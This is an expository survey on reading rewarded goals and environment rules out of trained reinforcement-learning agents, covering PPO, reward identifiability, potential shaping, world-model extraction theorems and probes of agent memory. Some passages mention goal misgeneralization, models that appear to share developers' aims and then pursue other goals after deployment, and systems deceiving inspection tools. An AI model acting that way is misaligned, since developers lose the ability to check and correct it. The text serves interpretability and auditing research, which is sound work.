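# Reading randomized goals and environment rules out of trained reinforcement-learning agents

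## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it changes to collect more reward. In most current work, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and training produces a long list of numbers that doesn't state the goal or describe the world in which the agent learned. Researchers have tried to recover both by examining the network, but their attempts are hard to judge unless somebody already knows the right answer. In a simulated world, the builder knows it, having decided what earns reward and how things behave.

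### Four objects on a grid

In a simple example, an agent that can step forward or turn is placed in a room of nine by nine tiles with a red circle, a green square, a blue pyramid and a yellow star. Before training, the experimenter secretly picks one of the four objects at random, in this case the pyramid. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for reaching the pyramid and 0 for reaching any other object. The objects are randomly rearranged at the start of each episode (one complete round of play). After enough episodes, the agent walks straight to the pyramid. The experimenter then gives an analyst only the trained network, and the analyst has to work out which object was rewarded.

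A random guess is right one time in four. An analyst who does clearly better than that over many such networks must have extracted information from the files.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a library of grid worlds in which a program randomly chooses a goal and a set of rules for each task and hides both from the agent. A goal is only a condition to check, such as whether a red circle is next to a green circle. A rule changes the world. For example, when the agent puts a blue pyramid beside a purple square, a rule might replace both with a red circle. The library includes ready-made collections of up to three million different tasks.

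### Why anyone wants to do this

People mostly want to check what a system is pursuing before they rely on it, and its behavior may not show this. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside a network because a model can appear to share its developers' aims and then competently pursue different ones after deployment.

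*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) gives Evan Hubinger's understanding of how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw the use of such checks. In this view, if developers inspect a system before deployment and find that it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they can discard it and train another. This works only if the system is not actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

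The same post describes "microscope AI", a name that Nick Cammarata coined. Olah had already written about the idea in an essay called *Visualizing Representations*, and Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had discussed similar ones. Developers would train a model on a large body of data, look inside to find out what it had learned, and use those findings to guide their own decisions, without ever letting the model act. Olah's illustration, as Hubinger reports it, contrasts Google Translate, which provides translations, with an imagined interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents. The proposal was to use predictive models in place of agents, so applying it to reinforcement learning takes a further step. One would train a policy in a simulator, keep it there, and read out what it had learned about that world. An experimenter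 who wrote the simulator's rules would learn nothing new about them this way, but could still test whether the reading method works.

### From reward to weights

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates an internal state, and chooses an action; the environment responds with the next observation. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. An observation often shows only part of the world's state. In the grid example, the agent might see only the few tiles in front of it. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls this partial observability.

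The policy network is the neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions, say 0.7 for stepping forward and 0.15 each for turning left and right. It repeatedly multiplies and adds numbers, applying a simple nonlinear function between layers. The multipliers and offsets are called weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results, which change with the input, are called activations. In networks that process images, a layer's activations form many grids, called channels. Some policy networks are small. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained Atari-playing networks that take in 128 numbers from the console's memory, pass them through two layers of 64 units and output probabilities for 18 actions. Each network has 13,586 weights.

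Many of the agents in this literature learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating. The agent plays for a while with its current weights. Meanwhile a second network, the critic, predicts from each state how much reward is still to come. Comparing the reward that followed an action (plus the critic's forecast for the state where play broke off) with what the critic had predicted beforehand gives the action's advantage, $A_t$. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected. The update then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, by adjusting the weights to increase

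$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.5 and turned out well brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. Then the agent plays again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

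The reward affects the policy network only indirectly, through $A_t$, which matters to an analyst. The network never receives the reward function as an input, and PPO never copies it into the weights. In the four-object world, an agent that reaches the pyramid by chance becomes slightly more likely to repeat the moves that took it there. Thousands of these small updates produce a network that heads for pyramids, although none of the updates includes the label "pyramid".

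The critic is different because training fits it directly to reward. An analyst who had it could feed in four pictures, each with the agent beside a different object, and see which object raises the predicted reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. The experiment changed one feature of a state while holding the rest fixed and recorded how the critic's prediction changed. The agent's inventory had a large influence, which the paper interprets as the critic using it to gauge progress through the episode. The paper concludes that a PPO agent's critic learns a model of the agent's environment. It therefore matters whether the saved file includes the critic. Kundu trained it as a separate network and never saved it. In other designs, which Schulman and colleagues allow, the policy and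 critic share layers, and the layers that choose actions may then retain some of what the critic learned about reward.

### Procedural generation and the known answer

Procedural generation means that a program builds each level or task from random numbers, so an agent rarely meets the same one twice. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 games in which the program varies the level layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. The original purpose was to stop agents from memorizing levels. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent on the early ones but learned almost nothing about levels in general. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unfamiliar levels as on familiar ones.

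This also matters for reading goals. If the pyramid never moved, the agent could perform perfectly by memorizing a route, and its network might contain nothing about pyramids.

Generating a task also produces an answer key. In XLand-MiniGrid, the goal is a short row of integers, where the first gives the type of goal and the rest identify the objects. The simulator needs this row to give out reward, so it exists for every task. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to compute the exact sequence of subgoals that solves each task, even though the agent sees neither the goal nor the rules.

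The answer key records what the experimenter rewarded, which is not always what the agent learned. Suppose the pyramid always appeared in the top-right corner during training. "Go to the pyramid" and "go to the corner" would earn the same reward in every episode, so the agent could learn either goal or a mixture of the two (as in the maze network studied by Mini and colleagues). When an agent competently pursues an unintended goal after conditions change, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. An analyst who answered "the corner" would be marked wrong under the key, even though that may well be what the agent learned.

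### What there is to read, and where it could be

People speak loosely of reading "the goal" out of a network, and the phrase covers different quantities in different places.

Suppose first that the goal varies by episode. At the start of each episode, the experimenter randomly picks a new rewarded object and uses a coloured tile to show which one it is. The weights are the same in every episode, so they cannot encode which object is rewarded in the current one. At most, they encode a procedure for using the tile. While the tile is in view, the identity of the rewarded object can appear in the activations. If the tile vanishes after the first step, or if there is no tile and the agent must try objects until one gives a reward, the agent needs memory, which is an internal state carried from step to step. This memory usually comes from a recurrent network, whose activations at one step feed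 into the next.

Finding such a target in the activations is less impressive when the agent can see it, since the analyst may only be reading the input back. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods on language models, avoids a similar problem by training a decision rule into the model's weights. If the rule were written in the prompt, a method could succeed by reading the text.

In the original version of the example, the pyramid gave the reward throughout training. Training therefore fixed the goal, and if the goal is stored anywhere, it is in the weights. The goal also affects the activations, but no activation has to represent it. The agent never experienced an episode in which the star gave the reward, so a signal distinguishing the two cases would not have helped it. This means researchers can't use one of their most common tools, the probe, on this agent alone. A probe is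 a small model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's activations, and it needs examples in which the quantity takes different values. One agent with one fixed goal supplies only one value. To get variation, the experimenter has to train many agents, each with its own randomly drawn goal, and compare them.

An agent can store information about the rules or physics of its world in either its weights or its memory. If a patch of ice carries the agent two tiles instead of one in every episode, any adjustment for the ice is in the weights. Researchers who train robots in simulation often vary friction or mass from one episode to the next, a practice known as domain randomization, so that the agent learns to handle the whole range. Such an agent does better if it estimates the current friction from the results of its last few moves, and that estimate would be in memory. An agent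 may also have no internal description of a rule, because a policy that always turns one tile early near ice performs well and need not contain anything that resembles a description of ice.

### What the analyst has, and what the analyst knows

The narrowest form of access is the weights alone. Kundu printed them as text, one line for each input unit, and gave them to a language model that could not run the policy network. In principle, the weights determine everything the network would do, and a patient analyst could work through the arithmetic by hand. But this form of access includes no sample of the inputs the agent encountered.

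At the next level, the analyst can run the network on chosen inputs, record the activations, and change some of them to see the effect. This is much more powerful, but the analyst still has to invent the inputs. Someone who doesn't know that input 37 means "pyramid on the tile ahead" will have trouble testing how the network responds to pyramids.

An analyst who also has access to the environment can run the agent in it and watch. In the four-object case, this is almost enough to identify the goal, because the agent walks to the pyramid.

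These levels don't match the ones usually used in AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs only), white-box access (weights, activations and the ability to retrain) and "outside-the-box" access (code, documentation and training data). The first two levels above both fall within white-box access. The experimenter's private note about the pyramid is outside-the-box information, and an analyst who sees the training code has in effect seen the note.

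How much the analyst knows is separate from how much the analyst can access. A blind analyst examines the network without knowing its reward, its goal or the rules of its environment, while an informed analyst knows the environment and its settings during the analysis. The "auditing game" in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* is a blind test in which one researcher secretly modifies a network and another has to diagnose the change using only interpretability tools. Anyone who trains a probe is informed, because the probe needs the right answers as training data. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether someone who didn't know what to look for would have found it.

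*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses both arrangements on language models with planted quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. In the blinded tests, one language model sees an interpretability tool's output and proposes a hypothesis about the quirk, and a second model, which is told what the quirk is, grades the hypothesis. In the unblinded tests, the experimenters score the tool's output directly for words related to the quirk. A tool could do well on the unblinded tests and still be of little help to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for.

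Blindness also comes in degrees. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 experiments, where a language model named games from a policy's weights, the input channels were labeled with their roles, including "reward targets" and "obstacles". These labels gave the model considerably more information than an unlabeled list of numbers would.

An analyst can also give the right answer without examining the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that systems built on language models may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. If the four objects had been a gold coin, a rock, a leaf and a skull, and the experimenter had picked a sensible target, most people would have said "the coin" without opening the file. Such an answer is prior-driven, meaning that it comes from what is common or famous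 and would be the same for any network. If the experimenter draws the target at random, "the coin" is right a quarter of the time.

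## What behaviour alone leaves undecided about an agent's reward and world

Watching an agent takes less work than analysing its network, so it is useful to know how much behaviour alone can reveal. Suppose an analyst knows exactly what the agent does in every situation. Several theorems describe what the analyst still can't determine about the agent's reward, and a few describe what the analyst can infer about its world. When the same behaviour fits two answers, the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart, which the network's internals might provide.

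### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behavior and infers a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an agent that behaves optimally, and characterized the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. In every state $s$, the policy's action $\pi(s)$ must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action $a$ leads to:

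$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected sum of rewards from $s'$ onward under the policy $\pi$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, for example 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

These conditions are inequalities, so they define a region of rewards rather than a single one. Adding two solutions gives another solution, as does multiplying one by a positive number. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of the inequalities, whatever the agent does.

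Martin adds in *Lecture6 IRL* that a constant reward in all states also explains any policy. This is true only if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts. If reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step does best by staying away from the goal.

Practical methods get a single answer by adding a criterion. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes early methods as picking the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies. This convention is reasonable, but the behavior doesn't show that the experimenter used that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the general impossibility of robustly identifying rewards from demonstrations among the approach's inherent difficulties.

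### One corridor, two rewards

Zero rewards are easy to dismiss. A more troublesome family comes from potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies stay optimal. Experimenters use this to give an agent hints along the way without changing what it should end up doing.

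A corridor has three tiles, A, B and C. The agent starts at A and gets a reward of 1 for entering C, where the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=5$ and $\Phi(C)=0$, the step from A to B earns $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the step from B to C earns $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -4$.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
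| Step from B to C | 1 | −4 |
| Return from A, walking straight to C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Return from B, walking straight to C | 1 | −4 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent gains nothing by shuttling between A and B forever, despite the 4.5 for each step from A to B. Stepping back gives −5, which exactly cancels the 4.5 after discounting. Waiting at B gives −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −5 over an endless wait, so the best move at B is still to accept the −4 and finish. Along any path, all the potentials cancel except the starting tile's, so shaping shifts the discounted total of every plan from the same start by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

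Both agents walk from A to C, but a fully trained critic would predict 1 at B under the original reward and −4 under the shaped one. An analyst who has the critic and knows how the tiles connect can recover the reward for each step the agent takes by subtracting $\gamma$ times the prediction after the step from the prediction before it. For the step from A to B, this gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$ under the original reward and $0.9 - 0.9 \times (-4) = 4.5$ under the shaped one. So an agent's internals can hold information that its behaviour lacks, provided the critic was saved.

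That information can also mislead. A blind analyst who sees the prediction fall from 0.9 at A to −4 at B might well report that the agent avoids B, even though it walks to B every time.

The policy network is a worse place to look than the critic, since PPO trains it only on the advantage, which for a single step is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward $r$ and subtracts $\Phi$ from each of the critic's predictions, and the two changes cancel. With a perfect critic, the shaped and unshaped rewards would produce the same updates. Training runs with the same starting weights and random numbers would then end with the same policy network, so no method of reading it could tell the rewards apart. Real critics start out wrong, so two real training runs would diverge and might leave different traces in the policy network. Those traces may not be readable,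 though, and a language model that examined policy weights in 2026 failed to guess the shaped rewards.

### What other kinds of data can separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and co-authors, examines in general which rewards remain indistinguishable under different kinds of data. The corridor is a small example of this.

Suppose the agent sometimes errs, choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, as many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume. An analyst can then use the frequency of errors to infer how much better one action is than another. At B, going forward is worth 1 under the original reward and stepping back is worth 0.81, a gap of 0.19. Under the shaped reward the values are −4 and −4.19, which is the same gap. If the probabilities are proportional to $e^{10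 \times \text{value}}$, the agent goes forward 87% of the time under either reward. Tripling the original reward would raise this to 99.7%, so an analyst who knows how noisy the agent is can infer the reward's scale from its behavior, but still can't detect the shaping.

Judgments about fragments of behavior can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Someone who scores the two steps separately by the original reward ranks the step into C above the step into B, while the shaped reward reverses the order. Scores for complete episodes from A can't distinguish the rewards, because both give 0.9.

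An analyst could also observe optimal policies for the same reward in other environments. Armstrong and Mindermann summarize a distinction by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh between two kinds of ambiguity. Some ambiguity is only a matter of representation, as when one reward is five times another, and is harmless. The rest disappears if the analyst can observe optimal policies in a class of environments that covers all possible dynamics. However, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains when the reward may depend on the tile where the agent lands, because the shaping terms cancel in every environment. The method also requires an optimal policy for each new set of dynamics, all for the same unknown reward. An analyst with one trained network has only one policy, which may perform badly once the environment changes.

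Behavior can still reveal quite intricate rules. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, studied tasks with several stages, such as fetching a key before opening a door. They represent each task as a reward machine, a small automaton that moves between stages as events occur and gives rewards that depend on the stage. The analyst can't see the rewards or the stages and doesn't know which tiles matter.

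If an agent on the same tile acts differently after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages. The method turns every such pair into a constraint, and a logic solver searches for an automaton that satisfies them all. Shehab and colleagues proved that histories no longer than the number of tiles times the square of the maximum number of stages are enough. For a nine-by-nine room with at most three stages, that is $81 \times 9 = 729$ steps.

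The inferred automaton is still only one of those that would produce the same policy. The proof also assumes that the analyst knows how the world responds to actions and has the agent's exact action probabilities after every relevant history, so only the reward is unknown. Examining the agent's internals might shorten the search, because an agent with memory must track the stage somewhere in its activations whenever the stage affects its actions.

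### Agents that may be bad at their goals

These results all assume that the agent is good at getting reward or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. The analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

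If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any policy, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. In the corridor, an agent that walks to C might earn reward there and plan competently, or it might lose reward there and have a planner that always picks the worst option. The second description flips the sign of both the reward and the planner, so the behaviour is the same.

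The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argued that this doesn't help. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
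- a planner that takes whatever pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does;
- a planner that takes whatever pays least right now, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does.

The sign-flipped version of a sensible pair is also about as short as the original. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any favoured pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the sensible explanation of a human is much longer than the absurd ones.

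They studied human preferences, and an analyst of a trained network is in a better position because a planner that seeks out the worst option isn't a serious candidate for an agent that PPO trained successfully. But the analyst knows this from the training, not from the agent's behavior. This knowledge also helps least where people most want an answer. Suppose an agent that trained with the pyramid always in the corner still heads to the corner after the experimenter moves the pyramid. Everything it does fits both an agent that is competently pursuing the corner and one that is pursuing the pyramid but fails to notice the move.

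An analyst with access to the agent's internals can check whether any activation tracks the pyramid's new position, and whether changing that activation redirects the agent. These tests give evidence about which description is better, but they don't always separate the goal cleanly from the planner, because training never required the two to be separate. For a small network that reacts directly to what it sees, "reward 1 for doing what the policy does" may be about as faithful a description as any other.

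### Predicting the agent in a changed world

Knowing an agent's reward isn't enough to determine what it will do after conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on this behaviour for agents that act as if they had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility. The key assumption, which they call grounding, is that the agent's model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each decision in the original environment.

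The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can observe, and blood pressure also affects recovery. In the original environment, treatment 1 works for three of the types and treatment 0 for two. The hospital then wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types had before.

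Two causal models exactly match the original data, including the frequency of every combination of blood pressure and recovery. With blood pressure fixed, the first model predicts recovery for 80% of patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0, while the second predicts 40% under treatment 1 and 80% under treatment 0. An optimal agent would choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second. Collecting more data of the original kind would not show which model the agent has.

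The bound comes from the cases whose outcomes are unknown. The new blood pressure occurred in 40% of the original cases, so the outcome at that level is unknown for the other 60%. All of the 40% recovered under treatment 1, so its worst case is a recovery rate of 0.4. Half of them recovered under treatment 0, so its best case is $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. For situations like this one, Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than some alternative's worst case. Neither treatment can be ruled out here, because treatment 0's best case (0.8) is better than treatment 1's worst case (0.4), and treatment 1's best case (1) is better than treatment 0's worst case (0.2). If the new blood pressure had been more common in the original data, fewer outcomes would have been unknown and a prediction might have been possible.

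If the agent learns that some part of the world has changed, and nothing specifies how, the bounds disappear and the observer can't rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent has adopted a substitute for the measured utility and nobody knows how the two are related, which is the situation an analyst faces when goal misgeneralization is possible. Knowing something about the relationship restores a bound, although a looser one.

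Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the observer not knowing the mechanisms that produce the agent's decisions, which is an argument for examining the agent's internals. They also stress that their causal model is a mathematical representation and makes no claim about the system's real architecture, so an analyst may find nothing in the network that resembles the model.

Someone who can run the network can also test it directly, by feeding it the record of a patient on the second drug and seeing which treatment it picks, as long as the input format can express the change. The theorems' limits apply to people who have only a record of past behavior. Interpretation is most useful for changes that the analyst can't simulate or hasn't thought of.

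### Working out the world from an agent's choices

The other unknown is the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode an approximate model of its environment, and gives a procedure for extracting that model.

They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent sees the full current state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the rules don't change over time. The agent takes a goal as input and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals ("reach this tile, then do that") or a choice between sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

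Suppose the analyst wants to know how often the agent slides two tiles instead of one when it steps onto a patch of ice, and the true probability is 0.3. The analyst gives the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways: turn left first and then slide on at most $k$ of ten steps onto the ice, or turn right first and then slide on more than $k$ of ten. The first turn shows which option the agent chose.

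The analyst repeats the question with larger values of $k$. The chance of at most two slides in ten is 38%, so when $k=2$ a perfect agent turns right. The chance of at most three is 65%, so when $k=3$ it turns left. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. By repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome, the analyst gets a complete table of the world's rules. The error for a transition with true probability $p$ and estimate $\hat p$ is at most

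$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten attempts has 21 subgoals, because each attempt counts as two and the opening turn as one. For the ice and a perfect agent, the error bound is then about 0.14. With 100 attempts it falls to 0.05, or to 0.06 for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate. Even a poor agent can therefore reveal a lot if it copes with long enough goals. This doesn't hold for rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability. The agent may not have had to learn a hidden rule that seldom applies.

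Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 random steps and goals with a depth setting of 10, and fell to 0.031 with 10,000 training steps and a setting of 200 or more. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But these agents built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The test therefore shows that choices can reveal a model that an agent was designed to build, but not how well the procedure works on a network trained by PPO.

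The theorem covers fewer agents than the paper's title might suggest. The four-object agent accepts no goals as input, so the analyst cannot test it with different goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that are optimal only for goals one step ahead need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

The theorem guarantees that the agent's weights contain this information, because they determine its choices. It doesn't guarantee that any particular part of the network represents the chance of sliding. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may also have learned more about the world than its choices reveal, for instance because it plans badly, in which case a probe might find what their procedure misses. Their procedure comes close to a blind reading of the rules, since the analyst needn't know any of the probabilities, but the analyst must still know the list of states and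 actions to state the goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing the agent to act at random and to see only part of the world, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two alternatives by coin toss every time, achieve half of the best possible success rate and reveal nothing.

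For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The analyst can offer the agent a choice between one slide and several steps in a row without a slide. If the true probability of a slide is 0.3, the agent prefers three steps without a slide (34%) to one slide (30%), but prefers one slide to four steps without (24%). If the agent is perfect, these two choices show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

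In the extension to partly hidden worlds, goals refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may never see, so the agent can reach a goal without knowing it. The best strategy in the proof is to make one informed choice at the start and then wander at random until the goal is reached. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Most trained agents face time pressure, because of discounting or a limit on episode length.

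Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing side of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from a world and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world, and their procedure derives a world from a policy and its goals. A fully blind analyst has only the policy. If a network outputs "right" on every tile of the corridor, the reward may be at C, or it may be at A in a world where the controls are reversed. The network is optimal in both cases. If the analyst can assume the agent is competent, a single recorded step is enough to decide between them.

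## Decoding randomized physics and hidden rules from agents' memory, from 2018

An analyst can tell from one recorded step which way a corridor's controls work, and an agent can learn this from its own steps. Under domain randomization, an agent with memory can estimate the current friction or mass in the same way. From 2018 onward, researchers looked for such estimates in agents' memory and usually found some evidence of them. It is less clear how much a blind analyst could have found.

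### Why an agent would estimate the physics

Suppose that stepping onto ice carries the agent one tile in half of all episodes and two tiles in the other half. In each episode the agent makes ten attempts to stop on a marked tile, choosing each time between an approach that suits short slides and one that suits long slides. Without memory it can't tell which kind of episode it is in, so it averages five successes whichever approach it prefers. With memory it guesses once, sees how far it slid, and gets the other nine right, averaging 9.5 successes.

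Reward alone can train a recurrent network to remember the length of a slide and use it in its next choice. The network's memory at each step is a function of the previous memory and the new observation, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t)$. At first, the length of a slide leaves only an accidental trace in $h$. Training strengthens the weights that carry this trace forward and connect it to the next choice, because those weights lead to more reward.

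*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) trained recurrent policies to push objects with a robot. The policies learned only in simulators with randomized physics, then adapted to unfamiliar physics while running. OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) measured how much memory helped a robot hand turn a block to requested orientations. On the physical robot, the policy with memory managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, against 3.5 for a policy without it. Each median comes from only ten trials, and the results with memory ranged from 1 to 50 rotations. In a simulator without randomization, the two kinds of policy learned equally fast and performed equally well, so memory seems to have helped because the physics varied.

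The same paper briefly reports an early attempt to decode the physics from the policy's memory. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, its memory was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

### How a probe works

To get a figure like that 80%, a researcher fits a probe to the memory:

1. Run the trained agent in many simulated episodes, each with its own block size, and save the memory $h$ at a chosen moment.
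2. Label each saved memory "larger" or "smaller", using the true size from the simulator.
3. Fit a classifier. The simplest computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the result is near 1 for large blocks and near 0 for small ones. The agent's own weights stay frozen.
4. Test the classifier on new episodes with newly drawn sizes, because it could have memorized the old ones.
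5. Repeat everything with an untrained network of the same design that receives the same observations.

If the probe scores just as well on the untrained network, its success is no evidence that the agent learned to estimate size. People often skip this comparison.

### The Rubik's cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's robot hand an object that was harder to manipulate, a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, and the policy only had to make the turns without dropping the cube.

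The simulator randomized the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity, the delay before a command took effect, slack in the motors and noise in the sensors, among other things. Training began with a single set of values based on measurements of the real robot. A program then widened a setting's range whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range. The policy received its goal and noisy positions of the fingertips and the cube, but never the physical settings.

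Akkaya and colleagues probed the agent's memory for four of the randomized settings: cube size (49 to 66 mm), cube mass (36 to 158 g), gravity (6 to 14 m/s²) and the length of a simulation step. A small network with 64 hidden units predicted whether each setting was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, it did little better than guessing. Within seconds, its accuracy for cube size passed 80%, but its accuracy for mass stayed at 50–60%, barely above chance.

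They suggest that the difference reflects what the policy needs, since extra mass makes turning a cube's face only slightly harder, while size matters more. They cite a policy that reoriented a plain block by tossing it around, whose memory contained more about mass. If they are right, a setting can vary widely in training and still leave almost no information about itself in memory.

Even the size estimate was coarse. A second probe divided the size range into eight equal bins, each about 2 mm wide. Eight equally likely bins carry 3 bits of uncertainty. The memory reduced this by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, leaving about as much uncertainty as four equally likely bins.

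Decoding was more accurate for policies trained with broader randomization. For the block policy, accuracy on size rose from 68% to 83% as the ranges widened. But the four policies behind these figures had also trained for different lengths of time, so the effects of randomization and training time can't be separated.

The main weakness is the control. Akkaya and colleagues compared later moments with the start of the episode, which shows that the information came from handling the cube, but not that training taught the network to keep it. When fingers grip a cube, their distance from its center is almost enough to determine its size, and the policy receives the positions of the fingers and the cube as input. An untrained recurrent network with the same input might also retain some of this information.

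Recent work on walking robots decodes more quantities at once. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) estimates the mass, center of mass and inertia of a robot's loaded body while it crosses a beam 20 cm wide. Training covered payloads up to 8 kg, and at 9 to 12 kg the estimates of mass, inertia and the height of the center of mass became less accurate, while estimates of the center's horizontal position remained accurate. A decoder that is accurate within the training range can therefore be wrong outside it. *SleepWalking* (2026) trains legged robots to walk without vision, partly by reconstructing hidden terrain and physical quantities from the robot's history. Successful decoding is therefore less surprising there than in the cube policy, which was not trained to reconstruct hidden quantities.

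### What an ideal Bayesian would remember

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether agents that adapt through memory compute what an ideal Bayesian would, which raised the question of how much an untrained network can retain. An ideal Bayesian starts with the correct odds for every possible setting and updates them perfectly as evidence arrives. For a coin of unknown bias, it only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. For a pair of slot machines with unknown payout rates (a two-armed bandit), it has to remember the wins and losses on each.

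Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks, each 20 steps long, that were simple enough to have an exact ideal Bayesian solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like this solution. To compare internal states, the researchers fitted one small network to translate the agent's memory into the Bayesian solution's state and another to translate back, then checked whether each translated state still produced the right output.

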